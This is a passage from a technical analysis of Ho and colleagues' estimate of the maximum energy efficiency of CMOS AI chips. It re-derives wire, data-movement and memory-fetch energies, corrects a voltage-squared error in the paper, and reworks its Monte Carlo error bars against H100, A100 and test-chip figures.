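The paper instead gives a range of 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18. Both numbers come out exactly if V replaces V² in the formula, the same error as in the H100 calculation. The paper's passage on leakage gives the most optimistic limit from wires as roughly 10^19, which matches the correct formula. The error matters most at low voltages. It lowers the top of the range by a factor of ten and the midpoint by a factor of four, from 1.8 × 10^16 to 4.4 × 10^15. With the correct formula, the midpoint for wires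 is almost the same as that for transistors, 1.9 × 10^16.

The top of the corrected range has little physical meaning. At that point, each wire would use 0.0025 aJ, which is less than the Landauer limit, and would hold a sixth of an electron's charge. This is not strictly impossible, because the noise limit applies to the whole logic node, including the transistor gates connected to the wire. But the wires would add almost nothing to the energy of the transistors.

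The two least realistic values are the minimum C_L and the minimum L. Raising them to 0.4 pF/cm and 75 nanometres increases the midpoint energy by a factor of 3.5. Wires would then use 0.19 fJ per operation, nearly all of the 0.21 fJ that the central ceiling allows.

### How far a bit can travel

Ho and colleagues assume that an operation needs only the wires inside an arithmetic unit. They acknowledge that real chips also use longer wires, especially for memory, but leave these out because they want an upper limit on efficiency.

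Moving data even a short distance can take much more energy than arithmetic. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, adding two 32-bit numbers takes 20 fJ, while moving them 1 millimetre takes 1.9 pJ, 95 times as much. For the 64 bits moved, this is about 30 fJ per bit per millimetre.

The figure agrees with the CV² formula for a wire carrying random bits. Miller points out that such a wire changes state only every second bit on average, and each change dissipates ½CV². The average energy is therefore ¼CV² per bit. At 0.7 volts and 2 pF/cm, this is 25 fJ per millimetre.

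The next table shows how far a chip could move one bit if it spent the entire 0.21 fJ on movement.

| | Energy per bit per millimetre | Distance for 0.21 fJ |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure (Communications of the ACM) | 30 fJ | 7 micrometres |
| 0.7 volts, full charge and discharge | 98 fJ | 2 micrometres |
| 0.7 volts, random data | 25 fJ | 9 micrometres |
| 0.245 volts, full charge and discharge | 12 fJ | 18 micrometres |
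| 0.245 volts, random data | 3 fJ | 70 micrometres |

Even at 0.245 volts, the midpoint of the voltage range, the energy for one operation can move a single bit less than a tenth of a millimetre, while the H100 is almost 3 centimetres across. Lowering the capacitance to 0.63 pF/cm would triple these distances. A chip can come near the ceiling only if nearly all its data stay close to the arithmetic units, or if each bit that travels further is used in many operations.

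### Keeping movement short in matrix units

Matrix multiplication makes both possible because it uses every input many times. In one common design, the multiply-accumulate units form a square grid, and each unit keeps a running total. Numbers from one matrix enter at the left and move one unit right at each step, while numbers from the other enter at the top and move down. In a grid of 32 by 32 units, each number is used in 32 multiplications but moves only between neighbouring units.

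The model's midpoint estimates give about as much wire as an FP4 multiply-accumulate unit needs to pass numbers to its neighbours. In the model, 300 wires of 49 nanometres add up to 15 micrometres per operation. A multiply-accumulate unit with 1,230 transistors, the FP4 count from the previous section, would be about 3.5 micrometres wide at the H100's transistor density. Passing two 4-bit numbers to the next units takes eight wires of that length, or 28 micrometres in total. A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so this is 14 micrometres per operation.

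Numbers from outside the grid must travel over additional wire. In a grid of n by n units, 2n new numbers support n² multiply-accumulates at each step. With 4-bit numbers, 4/n bits enter the grid per operation, counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations.

| Wires | Length per operation | Equivalent length for random data |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the arithmetic unit (midpoint of the model) | 15 micrometres | already counts only wires that switch |
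| Between neighbouring units, at today's density | 14 micrometres | 3.5 micrometres |
| From 1 mm away, 32 by 32 grid | 125 micrometres | 31 micrometres |
| From 1 mm away, 256 by 256 grid | 16 micrometres | 4 micrometres |

The last column divides the length by four because random data use only a quarter of CV² per bit. For a large grid with its data nearby, the extra wires increase the model's wire energy by roughly half, so leaving them out causes only a small error. For a small grid, or for data from several millimetres away, the longer wires use more energy than those in the model. The comparison also leaves out the clock, which must reach every unit in every cycle.

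The 4-bit test chip that reached 10.5 fJ per operation benefited from short distances. According to Dally (2024), *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, it has an area of 0.153 square millimetres and reuses data at several levels. The chip is therefore about 0.4 millimetres wide, and the H100 is about 70 times as wide. A full-size chip built from the same circuits would need more energy to distribute data among them.

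### Ways to reduce wire energy

**Smaller voltage swings.** A wire does not need the full supply voltage to carry a signal. Thermal noise on a 1-millimetre wire is only about 0.14 millivolts, so a swing of a few millivolts would be enough to distinguish a 1 from a 0. But the transistor at the receiving end needs a much larger voltage to switch. An amplifier can make up the difference, but it uses energy too. Miller notes that in long connections between chips, complex circuits can use more energy than the lower voltage saves.

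*Balanced Charge-Recycling Bus* (2016) describes a simpler design, built in a 16-nanometre process. It stacks two sets of wires between the supply and ground, so each set swings through only half the supply voltage. Charge leaving the upper set supplies the lower one. Halving the swing cuts the energy of each wire to a quarter. The design reached 6.5 to 23.3 fJ per bit per millimetre, partly because it uses a code that makes the wires change state less often.

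This method uses ordinary transistors and fits Ho and colleagues' definition of CMOS. However, its savings would not simply add to those from a lower supply voltage, because a 0.245-volt supply would leave each set of wires with only 0.12 volts, which is too low for ordinary logic to run efficiently.

**Better insulators and shorter wires.** New insulators and air gaps also fit the definition, but they can reduce the wire energy by at most a factor of three. Better routing saves less but needs no new materials. Magen and colleagues found that the Pentium M's wires were about 30% longer than the theoretical minimum. When they changed the routing software to prioritize the connections that used the most power, the dynamic power of five test blocks fell by an average of 14%, partly because smaller transistors could drive the wires.

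Stacking transistors in layers shortens wires more. Spreading a block of logic over four layers halves its width and the length of the wires that cross it. The definition does not exclude stacking, but heat is harder to remove from a stack, and the IRDS predicts that this will limit performance.

**New wire materials.** The definition excludes carbon nanotube wires, but this should have little effect on the ceiling. Nanotubes mainly offer lower resistance, which makes signals faster but does not change the charging energy, CV². Lower resistance would save energy indirectly, because long wires would need fewer amplifiers to keep signals fast. Miller cites an estimate that such amplifiers make up 50 to 80% of the gates on a chip.

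To send a bit, an optical link has to charge only the detector and the transistor input attached to it, rather than the whole length of the connection, so the energy hardly depends on distance. In Miller's example, a tiny detector, a short wire and a transistor input have a combined capacitance of 300 attofarads, and a light pulse of about 200 aJ produces a signal of 0.8 volts. The complete link needs more energy because the light source is not perfectly efficient and many links need timing circuits.

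Miller's target for a complete optical link is about 10 fJ per bit over distances from 1 centimetre to 10 metres. An electrical wire carrying random data at 0.245 volts uses that much energy per bit when it is about 3 millimetres long. Optical links that met the target would therefore save energy between distant parts of a chip and between chips, but not inside an arithmetic unit. Ho and colleagues' definition of CMOS excludes optical links. A chip that combined them with CMOS arithmetic could use less energy to move data over long distances than a chip that fits the definition, but it would still have to charge its short wires.

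## The energy of fetching data from memory

Most of the numbers that an AI chip works on come from DRAM on separate chips, and Ho and colleagues leave the energy of fetching them out of their model. Fetching one 4-bit number uses about 20 pJ, the same energy as 94,000 operations at the ceiling of 0.21 fJ each. A chip can therefore come near the ceiling only if it uses each number tens of thousands of times per fetch. Training can in principle do this, but generating text for a single user cannot, because each new token needs every weight only once.

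### From registers to DRAM

A processor has several levels of memory. Registers sit next to the arithmetic units and hold the numbers currently in use. Caches and buffers elsewhere on the chip are made of SRAM, which usually stores each bit in a circuit of six transistors. DRAM stores each bit as charge on a capacitor. Larger memories generally use more energy per access.

The best-known figures come from a 2014 talk by the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz and apply to a 45-nanometre process. Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google updated them in 2021 for a 7-nanometre process. Both sets give energy per 64-bit access, which the table converts to energy per bit.

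| Memory | 45 nanometres (Horowitz) | 7 nanometres (Jouppi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM, 8 kilobytes | 0.16 pJ | 0.12 pJ |
| SRAM, 32 kilobytes | 0.31 pJ | 0.13 pJ |
| SRAM, 1 megabyte | 1.6 pJ | 0.22 pJ |
| DRAM modules on a circuit board | 20 to 41 pJ | 20 pJ |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM2) | – | 4 to 7 pJ |

Horowitz also put register accesses at about 6 pJ per instruction.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips in the same package as the processor. Thousands of short wires connect the two, which saves most of the energy needed to send signals across a circuit board. Reviews still often quote the 2014 figure for DRAM, which is at least three times too high for HBM. For example, Patel and Singh (2026) use it for modern chips in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

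More recent figures depend on how much of the data's path they include. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) models the energy use of AI chips with published measurements of NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor of the H100. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of memory power on three NVIDIA H200 GPUs, which use a newer generation of memory called HBM3E. The memory drew up to 248 watts while delivering 4.52 trillion bytes per second, or 6.9 pJ per bit. *RPU* (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026) cites a lower reported value for HBM3E of 3.4 pJ per bit.

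| Access | Energy per bit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A100, shared memory beside the arithmetic units | 1.6 pJ | Karfakis and colleagues |
| A100, main on-chip cache | 4.7 pJ | Karfakis and colleagues |
| A100, HBM and the path across the GPU | 13.1 pJ | Karfakis and colleagues |
| A100, HBM alone | 4.6 pJ | Karfakis and colleagues |
| HBM3E, reported value | 3.4 pJ | Adiletta and colleagues |
| HBM3E, measured on the H200 | 6.9 pJ | Olgun and colleagues |
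| HBM4, modelled | 6.2 to 6.7 pJ | Olgun and colleagues |
| GDDR7, memory and link | 10.0 pJ | Karfakis and colleagues |

The H200 figure includes standby power and refresh, which may explain part of the gap between the two HBM3E values. The 5 pJ per bit that Ho and colleagues list for DRAM lies between them. That is reasonable for the memory alone, but on the A100, caches and wires inside the GPU use another 8.5 pJ per bit.

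The energy efficiency of DRAM is improving slowly. In the model of Olgun and colleagues, HBM4 at its top speed uses 0–6% less energy per bit than HBM3E, depending on the supply voltages.

### Where the energy of an access goes

Reading from DRAM takes several steps:

1. The memory activates a row of cells. Each cell shares its charge with a long wire called a bitline, and amplifiers detect the small change in voltage and store the whole row.
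2. The requested part of the row travels along wires inside the DRAM chip, then down through vertical connections to the base of the stack.
3. Drivers at the base send the data to the processor.
4. When the row is no longer needed, the memory closes it and resets the bitlines.

The capacitors also lose charge over time, so the memory must periodically refresh every cell, typically every 32 milliseconds.

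According to earlier work cited by Adiletta and colleagues, when a processor reads long runs of data, 74% of the energy goes to moving the data inside the memory stack, 14% to the connection with the processor and 12% to activating rows. In their own model, moving a bit one millimetre inside a DRAM chip takes 0.2 pJ. This is close to the 0.24 pJ that CV² gives for a millimetre of ordinary chip wire at HBM3E's 1.1 volts, so most of the energy used by DRAM goes to charging wires.

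Olgun and colleagues found direct evidence of this in 36 chips of the older HBM2 type. Power was 29% higher when every signal on one set of internal wires changed with each transfer than when the signals stayed constant. Reading drew three times as much current as refreshing.

Wires also explain why fetching data from a large SRAM uses more energy than fetching it from a small one. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) reports that the energy of a fetch grows with the size of the memory. A 1-megabyte memory has 128 times the capacity of an 8-kilobyte one, so it is about 11 times as wide if both have the same density. Horowitz's energy figures for the two memories differ by a factor of 10. At 7 nanometres they differ by less than a factor of two, presumably because the larger memory is now physically so small that parts of the access other than the wires use most of the energy.

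### What memory adds to each operation

Leaving out memory energy can only make Ho and colleagues' efficiency ceiling too high, so the ceiling is still a valid upper bound. Memory energy would also be hard to include, because the amount of data a chip fetches depends on its program and on-chip storage as well as on physics. But without it, the ceiling may be far above what a chip can reach on a particular task.

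The missing term is simple:

memory energy per FLOP = bits fetched per FLOP × energy per bit

At 5 pJ per bit, fetching a 4-bit weight takes 20 pJ. If the chip uses the weight for B multiply-accumulates, it does 2B operations, so the fetch adds 10/B pJ per FLOP. The fetch energy equals the H100's 0.7 pJ per FLOP when B is about 14, or about 57 if the weights have 16 bits, as in the arithmetic behind the H100 figure. For 4-bit weights, it equals the ceiling's 0.21 fJ per FLOP when B is about 47,000, or about 123,000 at the A100's 13.1 pJ per bit.

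*Pagoda* (Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same comparison as an energy balance point, the number of operations per byte at which arithmetic and memory use equal energy. At 40 pJ per byte fetched, this point is 57 operations per byte for the H100 and about 190,000 for a chip at the ceiling.

The balance point is higher for speed than for energy. The H100 can do 990 trillion operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so a program needs about 295 operations per byte to keep the arithmetic units fully used. Memory speed limits a program with 100 operations per byte, but the program still uses more energy on arithmetic than on DRAM. Prashanthi and colleagues found that the same can happen on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin AGX, a small computer for use outside data centres.

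More efficient arithmetic raises the energy balance point. If DRAM stays at 5 pJ per bit while arithmetic approaches the ceiling, memory will use most of the energy in any program with fewer than 190,000 operations per byte.

### The least data a matrix multiplication must move

A chip can reduce DRAM traffic by keeping more data in its own memory, but there is a limit. In 1981 H. T. Kung and Jia-Wei Hong proved that the traffic for multiplying two n × n matrices is at least proportional to n³/√S, where S is the number of words that fit in fast memory. Later work found the exact factor. Smith, Lowery and colleagues (2017), in *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication*, proved that multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix moves at least about

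2mnk/√S words

between slow and fast memory. The multiplication takes about 2mnk operations, so the minimum is 1/√S words per operation.

A simple method reaches this minimum. The chip keeps a square block of the result in fast memory, with √S totals along each side. At each step it fetches √S numbers from each input matrix, multiplies every number in one set by every number in the other, and adds the products to the totals. Each step fetches 2√S words for S multiply-accumulates, or 2S operations, which is 1/√S words per operation. *The MOMMS Family of Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2019) confirms that the bound is tight apart from smaller terms. *Red-blue pebbling revisited* (2019) tightens those terms and extends the result to parallel processors. The bound covers only ordinary matrix multiplication, not methods that save multiplications by doing more additions.

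The H100 has a 50-megabyte cache, which could hold 100 million 4-bit words. The square root of that number is 10,000, so the chip would have to fetch at least one word per 10,000 operations. At 20 pJ per word, DRAM adds 2 fJ per operation, almost ten times the total energy per operation at the efficiency ceiling. Reducing the DRAM energy to 0.21 fJ per operation would take 4.4 gigabytes of on-chip memory, because the energy falls only with the square root of the capacity.

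These figures assume that the running totals also have 4 bits. If the chip keeps them in FP32, as Blackwell GPUs do, 50 megabytes hold only 12.5 million totals, and the simple method adds 5.7 fJ per operation.

However, the bound applies to one multiplication at a time, with inputs read from DRAM and results written back to it. A chip can do better if it keeps the results of one network layer as inputs for the next and fetches only the weights. For example, the language model GPT-3 represents each token with 12,288 numbers. At 4 bits each, the numbers for 47,000 tokens take up 290 megabytes, plus several times as much for running totals in higher precision. The chip would then use each weight for 47,000 tokens per fetch, enough to match the ceiling. This works less well in training, because the chip has to save or recompute the intermediate results for the pass that adjusts the weights.

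On-chip memory uses energy too, and the same rule applies between a large SRAM and the arithmetic units. Jouppi (2025) reports in *Architectures for the AI Era* that the 256 by 256 grid of multiply-accumulate units in Google's AI chips uses fetched data more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold. Such a grid needs at least one new number per 256 operations. If each 4-bit number comes from a 1-megabyte SRAM at 0.22 pJ per bit, the SRAM adds 3.4 fJ per operation, 16 times the ceiling's budget.

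Lowering the SRAM's voltage from 0.7 to 0.245 volts would reduce this to about 0.4 fJ, but the memory in the design that Maras and colleagues simulated was unreliable below 0.7 volts. Small buffers between the SRAM and the grid could also reduce the energy. Reaching the ceiling therefore requires large improvements in on-chip memory as well as arithmetic, even for programs that rarely use DRAM.

### Training, prompts and token-by-token generation

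Language models use their weights in three main ways, with very different amounts of reuse. In training, the chip applies each weight to all the tokens in a batch. According to Mamaluy and colleagues, GPT-3's batches had 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or about a million tokens in total. When a trained model reads a prompt, it processes all the prompt's tokens together. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the previous ones. When serving a single user, the chip has to fetch all the weights again for every token it generates.

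The table assumes 4-bit weights, 5 pJ per bit fetched and arithmetic at the efficiency ceiling. It counts only the energy of fetching weights, and assumes that all intermediate results fit on the chip.

| Task | Uses per fetched weight | DRAM energy per FLOP | Maximum efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, one user | 1 | 10 pJ | 1.0 × 10^11 FLOP/J |
| Generation, 32 users | 32 | 0.31 pJ | 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP/J |
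| Prompt of 16,000 tokens | 16,000 | 0.63 fJ | 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/J |
| Training batch of a million tokens | 1,000,000 | 0.01 fJ | 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/J |

When a model generates output for one user, the maximum efficiency is one-fourteenth of the peak the H100 already reaches with 16-bit numbers, and more efficient arithmetic would barely raise it.

Large training runs also reuse each fetched weight less than the table suggests, because they divide each batch among many chips. If 100 groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model, each weight is used for about 10,000 tokens per fetch, and DRAM adds 1 fJ per operation.

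Serving more users at once increases reuse only for the weights. Each user has a separate key-value cache, which holds numbers the model computed for earlier tokens and reads again for every new one. Patel and Singh calculate that at a length of 128,000 tokens, Llama-3-70B needs 43 gigabytes of cache per user in 16-bit format, compared with 140 gigabytes for the weights. With 32 such users, the caches are about ten times as large as the weights.

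The model has eight query heads (parallel parts of the attention calculation) for each set of cached numbers, so each number fetched is used in eight multiply-accumulates. Even with a 4-bit cache, fetching adds 1.25 pJ per operation, however many users share the chip. Newer designs can compress the cache by roughly a factor of ten, which reduces the total energy per token.

Mixture-of-experts models reuse weights less because they send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, called experts. In Mixtral 8×7B, each token uses two of eight experts in every layer. With 32 users, each fetch of an expert's weights is used for an average of eight tokens instead of 32.

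Speculative decoding has the opposite effect. A small model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, so each fetched weight is used for several tokens. Adiletta and colleagues note that the method is effective only when few users share the chip.

Shorter weights improve the energy efficiency of generation more than that of arithmetic. Going from 4 to 2 bits halves the DRAM energy but hardly shrinks the adders in a multiply-accumulate unit. According to Patel and Singh, existing methods can compress weights to 3 or 4 bits with little loss of accuracy.

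### Memory's share of energy in current systems

Memory uses roughly a third to a half of a GPU's energy when a program mostly reads data. Olgun and colleagues measured 248 watts of memory power on the H200, which is 35% of the GPU's 700-watt limit. Adiletta and colleagues estimate from a published energy figure that HBM's share is 30 to 50% for small batches, and they attribute further losses to moving data across the H100's large die.

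Adiletta and colleagues also measured four H100s running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for 32 users. The GPUs used 90% of their power limit while reading prompts but only 34% while generating text. Generation used just 32% of the available memory bandwidth, so delays in starting calculations and passing data between chips also slowed it. In separate tests of single matrix multiplications, the energy per 16-bit operation was about 1 pJ for large batches and 10 to 1,000 times as much for small ones.

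The simple formula fits these results. At the A100's 13.1 pJ per bit, fetching a 16-bit weight and using it only once adds 105 pJ per operation, about 100 times the energy of an efficient arithmetic operation.

Some of the energy in generation goes to useless arithmetic. An A100's matrix units work on fixed-size blocks and fill unused places with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that this padding can multiply the number of operations by as much as 64. In one small-batch test, the extra arithmetic and on-chip traffic used up to 20.5% of the dynamic energy.

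Large 16-bit training multiplications depend much less on DRAM. If an A100 made the best possible use of its 40-megabyte cache, HBM would add about 0.05 pJ to the 0.70 pJ of each operation, or 7%. If the same chip reached the efficiency ceiling, it would use nearly all its energy on memory.

Published shares also depend on what the power sensors cover. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports figures for NVIDIA's GB10, which combines a GPU, a processor and ordinary low-power DRAM. The GPU used 59% of the package's energy, the processor cores used 10%, and the other components, including the DRAM, used the remaining 31%. The GB10 used 39% less energy than a workstation graphics card when only its GPU was counted, but 3% more when the whole package was counted.

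### Stacked memory

Most DRAM energy is used in the wires, so shortening them saves the most. Adiletta and colleagues propose a version of HBM with the same bandwidth along the edge of the processor but much less capacity. Removing memory cells makes each DRAM chip smaller and shortens its wires. In their model, a 768-megabyte stack uses 1.45 pJ per bit, while the reported value for HBM3E is 2.4 times as much. The smaller stack costs 81% more per gigabyte, and a large AI model needs many more stacks.

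Manufacturers can also place DRAM directly on top of the processor. Karfakis and colleagues cite a 2020 design whose interface uses 0.88 pJ per bit, although a complete memory access presumably uses more. Stacked memory fits Ho and colleagues' definition of CMOS as long as memory and logic remain separate.

The next table shows how much each option would help with 4-bit numbers. The last row is a hypothetical case in which the memory uses energy only to activate its rows, at the 0.18 pJ per bit that Adiletta and colleagues assume.

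| Memory | Energy per bit | DRAM energy per FLOP with 50 MB on chip | On-chip memory needed for 0.21 fJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, whole path | 13.1 pJ | 5.2 fJ | 30 GB |
| DRAM figure of Ho and colleagues | 5 pJ | 2.0 fJ | 4.4 GB |
| Low-capacity HBM | 1.45 pJ | 0.58 fJ | 370 MB |
| DRAM on the processor, interface only | 0.88 pJ | 0.35 fJ | 140 MB |
| Row activation only | 0.18 pJ | 0.07 fJ | 6 MB |

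The required on-chip capacity grows with the square of the DRAM's energy per bit, so stacked memory could bring DRAM energy for large multiplications close to the ceiling's budget with a few hundred megabytes on the chip. It would help generation much less. With one user, low-capacity HBM still adds 2.9 pJ per operation, and row activation alone adds 0.36 pJ.

Heat limits how much computing a stacked chip can do. Karfakis and colleagues modelled chips the size of an A100 with DRAM on top, and limited them to 250 watts instead of the A100's 400. With unchanged logic, the chips generated text 1.85 times as fast as an A100 but trained only 1.17 times as fast. When the logic was also made more efficient, the best design for generation had no large cache, while the best for training kept a cache a quarter of the A100's size, because removing it would have multiplied DRAM traffic by 2.6.

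A chip can also avoid DRAM by storing all the weights in SRAM. At 0.12 pJ per bit, reading a 4-bit weight from a small SRAM for a single use adds 0.23 pJ per operation. DRAM, at 5 pJ per bit, adds 43 times as much. But SRAM takes up far more space. Adiletta and colleagues report that a 70-billion-parameter model needs four of Cerebras's wafer-sized processors or hundreds of Groq's smaller chips.

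### Computing inside the memory

Processing-in-memory puts arithmetic units inside the memory chips, so weights travel only a short distance. Patel and Singh consider it the most promising near-term way to address the limits of memory, as a supplement to GPUs. If row activation were the only DRAM energy use left, DRAM would add 0.36 pJ per operation for one user, about 1/28 of today's amount.

Analog designs go further by computing in the memory cells themselves. In a common version, each cell stores a weight as a conductance. The chip applies the inputs as voltages, and each cell passes a current equal to its input times its weight. The currents from a column of cells add up on a shared wire, so the chip gets the sum without reading out any weights.

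Mamaluy and colleagues expect some analog designs to use 1 to 100 fJ per multiply-accumulate at the device level, or 0.5 to 50 fJ per FLOP. For generation with one user, fetching weights from DRAM takes 200 to 20,000 times as much energy. But the analog designs would use 2 to 240 times as much energy as digital arithmetic at its efficiency ceiling, so analog memory would help most where weights are reused little.

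Complete systems save less than these device figures imply. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, warn that converters between digital and analog signals, calibration, and imperfect cells can each cancel the savings. Attention also suits such arrays poorly, partly because of how it reads the key-value cache. Ho and colleagues' definition of CMOS excludes both digital and analog chips that compute in memory.

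## Combining the terms into a central value and error bars

Ho and colleagues add the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires and get a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule for the maximum efficiency. The two energies are almost equal at the midpoints of their ranges. The result depends mainly on the assumption that the capacitance of transistors and short wires can fall by about 95% from its present level. With today's capacitances at the same low voltage, the formula gives about 5 × 10^14 operations per joule. Energy figures from the industry roadmap give an even lower efficiency.

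### The two terms at their midpoints

The energy per operation is

E = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V²

| Input | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch, Q_S | 0.03 to 1 aJ | 0.17 aJ |
| Transistor switches per operation, N_T | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance per length, C_L | 0.2 to 2 pF/cm | 0.63 pF/cm |
| Average wire length, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Wires charged per operation, N | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
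| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.245 V |

The midpoints are geometric means, which lie halfway along each range on a logarithmic scale. They give:

- Transistors: 0.173 aJ × 300 = 52 aJ
- Wires: 0.63 pF/cm × 49 nm × 300 × (0.245 V)² = 55 aJ

The total is 107 aJ per operation, or 9.3 × 10^15 operations per joule. This is twice the published central value.

The terms are balanced only when the inputs are near their midpoints. If every input takes its most favourable value, an operation uses just under 1 aJ, 92% of it in transistors. If every input takes its least favourable value, an operation uses 44 fJ, 93% of it in wires.

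### Why random sampling lowers the central value

Ho and colleagues get their published value from a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for each input, calculates the energy per operation, and repeats this many times. The central value is the geometric mean of the results.

The inputs follow log-uniform distributions, in which intervals spanning the same ratio are equally likely. For example, a switch count between 30 and 300 is as likely as one between 300 and 3,000. Values outside an input's range have zero probability. This choice is reasonable when only the order of magnitude is in doubt.

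Sampling lowers the central efficiency because the two energies add up. Suppose each term has a midpoint of 50 aJ, for a total of 100 aJ. If one draw makes the transistor term ten times higher and the wire term ten times lower, the total is 500 + 5 = 505 aJ. The drop in wire energy offsets only a small part of the rise in transistor energy. In a typical draw, one term is about six times as large as the other and accounts for most of the total.

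The published table lists N and N_T as separate inputs, although the text sets them equal because every switch charges at least one wire. If the simulation draws them separately, half the draws have fewer wires than switches, which contradicts that reasoning.

Ho and colleagues also suspect that C_L, L and V depend on each other in ways they cannot specify. For example, moving wires apart lowers their capacitance per metre but makes them longer. To allow for this, they use a Gaussian copula, a method of drawing random numbers that tend to rise and fall together while each keeps its own distribution. The strength of the correlation varies from draw to draw and averages 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1. They don't know the direction of the correlations either, so they reverse the assignment of values to inputs with a probability of one half.

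They call this treatment ad hoc, but argue that ignoring correlations would make the estimate overconfident. If the simulation reverses each input independently, however, this treatment doesn't change the variance of the logarithm of the wire energy, because positive and negative correlations cancel on average. The variance increases only if the inputs mostly move together.

The next table gives approximate results for several versions of the model. The spread is the standard deviation in orders of magnitude.

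| Version | Central value (FP4 operations per joule) | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoints only | 9.3 × 10^15 | – |
| N and N_T separate, no correlations | 5.3 × 10^15 | 0.62 |
| N and N_T separate, C_L, L and V rise together | 4.8 × 10^15 | 0.69 |
| N equal to N_T, no correlations | 6.9 × 10^15 | 0.71 |
| Published result | 4.7 × 10^15 | 0.7 |

Separate draws with positive correlations fit the published result best. Using one number for both counts, as the text implies, would raise the central value by about 30%, which is small compared with the error bars.

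The published range for wires mistakenly uses V in place of V², but judging from the table, the simulation seems to use V² correctly. With V, separate uncorrelated draws would give a central value of 2.4 × 10^15, about half the published one.

### Reading the error bars

The intervals below assume that the logarithm of the ceiling follows a bell curve with a spread of 0.7 orders of magnitude. The last column is the ceiling, converted to FP16 with the square rule, divided by the H100's efficiency.

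| Interval | FP4 operations per joule | Energy per operation | Multiple of the H100 at FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation (68%) | 9.4 × 10^14 to 2.4 × 10^16 | 0.04 to 1.1 fJ | 41 to 1,040 |
| 90% | 3.3 × 10^14 to 6.7 × 10^16 | 0.015 to 3 fJ | 15 to 2,900 |
| All inputs at their extremes | 2.3 × 10^13 to 1.0 × 10^18 | 0.001 to 44 fJ | 1 to 45,000 |

Ho and colleagues write in their web summary that there is room for energy efficiency to improve by a further 50 to 1,000 times. This range covers roughly one standard deviation on either side of the central estimate, so under their model there is about a one-in-three chance that the true maximum lies outside it.

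They also conclude that improvements have a 50% chance of ending before efficiency reaches 200 times the H100's. The chance should be at least 50%, because the model describes a physical upper bound and chipmakers could stop well short of it due to cost, speed or manufacturing problems.

The spread of the result depends little on how the input ranges are interpreted. Treating each as the 90% interval of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, instead of as a range with hard ends, would increase the spread by only about 5%.

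### Which inputs matter most

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their midpoints. The ceiling is 9.3 × 10^15 when all inputs are at their midpoints. The last column shows how much each input contributes to the variance of the simulated results, assuming that N and N_T are the same number and that the inputs are uncorrelated.

| Input | Ceiling at lowest value | Ceiling at highest value | Ratio | Share of variance |
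|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of switches and wires | 9.3 × 10^16 | 9.3 × 10^14 | 100 | 66% |
| Supply voltage | 1.6 × 10^16 | 2.6 × 10^15 | 6.3 | 10% |
| Energy per switch | 1.6 × 10^16 | 2.8 × 10^15 | 5.5 | 10% |
| Wire length | 1.5 × 10^16 | 3.7 × 10^15 | 4.1 | 6% |
| Wire capacitance per length | 1.4 × 10^16 | 4.4 × 10^15 | 3.3 | 4% |

The remaining 4% or so comes from interactions between the inputs.

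The number of switches contributes the most uncertainty because it multiplies both terms, while each of the other inputs affects only one. If the simulation draws N and N_T separately, their combined share falls to 43%, because a high value of one often coincides with a low value of the other. Separate draws understate the uncertainty in the switch count, but the correlations in the wire term happen to add about as much back.

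A better count of the transistors in an arithmetic unit would therefore narrow the published error bars more than anything else. It would probably not change the central value much, since a count for a complete FP4 multiply-accumulate also gives about 300 switches per operation.

### Raising the lower ends

Several of the most favourable input values are unrealistic. Replacing them with the values suggested in the preceding sections changes the midpoints as follows.

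| Input | Published lower end | Revised lower end | New midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 0.03 aJ | 0.15 aJ | 0.39 aJ |
| Number of switches and wires | 30 | 100 | 550 |
| Wire capacitance per length | 0.2 pF/cm | 0.4 pF/cm | 0.89 pF/cm |
| Wire length | 12.5 nm | 75 nm | 119 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.2 V | 0.35 V |

At the new midpoints, transistors use 0.21 fJ per operation and wires use 0.70 fJ. If both counts are set to the same number and there are no correlations, sampling gives a central value of about 1.0 × 10^15 operations per joule and a spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude. The 90% interval runs from 1.5 × 10^14 to 6.8 × 10^15, so it still includes the published value.

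The new midpoint for switching energy almost equals the minimum that Mamaluy and colleagues give for reliable logic, about 100 kT or 0.4 aJ. They add that neural networks tolerate some errors and so could run below this minimum, which is a reason to keep lower values in the range.

These changes don't affect the upper ends of the error bars, which correct the most optimistic values but still assume that switching energy can fall close to the limit set by thermal noise.

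### A check against a real chip

The formula can also predict the energy use of an existing chip. The 4-bit test chip that Dally described uses 10.5 fJ per operation at 0.46 volts. Mamaluy and colleagues put the gate capacitance of a modern transistor at 64 attofarads (aF). A wire 240 nanometres long, the rough average per transistor on the H100, adds 48 aF. With 300 switches per operation, the formula gives

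300 × (64 + 48) aF × (0.46 V)² = 7.1 fJ

The formula's result is within a factor of 1.5 of the measured value. The agreement is partly luck, since half of the chip's input values were zero and the formula leaves out registers and the clock. But the agreement suggests that the model's structure is sound and that 300 switches is a realistic count.

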